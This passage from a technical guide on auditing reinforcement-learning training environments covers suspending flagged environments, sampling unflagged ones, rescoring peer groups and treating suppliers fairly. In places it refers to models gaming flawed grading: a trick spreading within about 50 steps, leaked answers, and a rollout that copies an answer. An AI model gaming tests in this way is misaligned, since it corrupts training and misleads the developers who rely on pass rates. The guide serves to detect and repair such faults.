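Suspending environments usually does little harm when there are plenty of them. The 139 flagged environments in the example make up less than 3% of the collection, so a developer could suspend them all, including the 99 sound ones, and barely reduce the supply of tasks. Suspension does more harm in a small family, where losing two environments might remove most of the training for a skill.

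A sudden rise in the pass rate is the best reason to suspend an environment before its review ends. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a trick took over within about 50 steps, so a review lasting several days could easily finish too late. An environment with an unusually low pass rate can more often wait for a reviewer, but not for long, because Anthropic found that impossible tasks also contribute to misaligned behaviour.

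Suspending or removing an environment does not undo what the model has already learned from it. If the reviewer confirms that a trick spread during training, the developer may have to return to a version of the model saved before the pass rate rose.

### Checking environments that nobody flagged

Reviews of flagged environments can't show which faults the method misses, and planted faults cover only the kinds someone thought to plant. Reviewers therefore also need to inspect a random sample of unflagged environments, using the same checks they use on flagged ones.

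The repair of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much flags can miss. After engineers had dealt with the 200 flagged tasks, Dan and colleagues reviewed the whole set and edited another 340. Many of these edits only narrowed a grading script to the relevant tests, but 94 added requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions had left out, a kind of fault the audits had covered.

A small random sample can detect only a high rate of missed faults. In the example with 5,000 environments, ten faulty ones remain among the 4,861 without flags, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain none of them. Finding no faults in 100 environments is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 3%, or some 145 missed faults. Finding none in 300 lowers that limit to about 1%, or 48 missed faults. Reviewing ten random environments a week would produce a sample of 300 in about seven months, though the early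 results may no longer apply if the method or the environments have changed.

### Correcting the peer groups

Reviewers should rescore the remaining environments after each confirmed fault. In the earlier case where J, K and L all leaked, the method flagged the healthy environments G and I and none of the leaking ones. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with G and I should consider whether their peers' pass rates were too high, and inspect some of those peers.

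Suppose the reviewer opens L, confirms the leak and removes L from the peer groups. This reverses the ranking, with J now scoring 5.8 and K 6.4, both above the limit of 3.5, while G, H and I all score between −1 and 0. These scores are provisional because each environment has only four peers left, but the reviewer can use them to find the right environments to inspect.

A confirmed fault also helps reviewers decide where to look next. Bolton and Hand report that when telephone investigators disconnected a fraudster's account, the fraudster would often call the same numbers from a new one. For environments, the useful links are shared templates, base images and subcontractors. A reviewer who finds later commits in one repository should check every environment built with the same preparation script, whatever its score.

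An innocent explanation for an outlier can also improve the peer groups. If L had turned out to be sound, and unusual only because its instructions name the files to edit, the developer could have recorded that attribute for every environment and used it in future matching.

### Fairness to suppliers

A flag is a reason to inspect an environment, not evidence that its supplier did anything wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a supplier with 100 sound environments has an 87% chance of receiving at least one flag. Large suppliers will therefore nearly always have flagged environments, and suppliers of unusual work may be flagged more often because there are few good peers to compare their environments with.

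Confirmed faults also usually have ordinary explanations. Buchanan and colleagues sorted the 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks by cause, and some had more than one. In 57% of the tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. In 43%, outside software or web content had changed, and in 29%, the computing environment or its resource limits caused problems. None of these causes implies intent, and a task broken by outside changes may have worked when its author delivered it.

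Fraud investigators have learned to be careful when they move from a ranked list to a decision. Bolton and Hand note that treating an innocent customer as a suspect damages the relationship. In the health insurance system that Zhou and colleagues studied, a person identified as a fraudster faces legal responsibility. A wrongly accused environment supplier could lose a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

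A developer should base payments and penalties on confirmed faults, and compare suppliers by the fault rates in random samples of their work. Flag counts are a poor substitute because they also depend on how many environments a supplier sells and how unusual those environments are. The developer should show the supplier the evidence, such as the failing reference solution or the rollout that copied an answer, and give it a chance to respond. The supplier doesn't need the exact thresholds, which would help a dishonest supplier stay below them. If the evidence suggests sabotage, the developer should preserve the environment and its change history before asking for a repair, which could overwrite the record of who introduced the fault.
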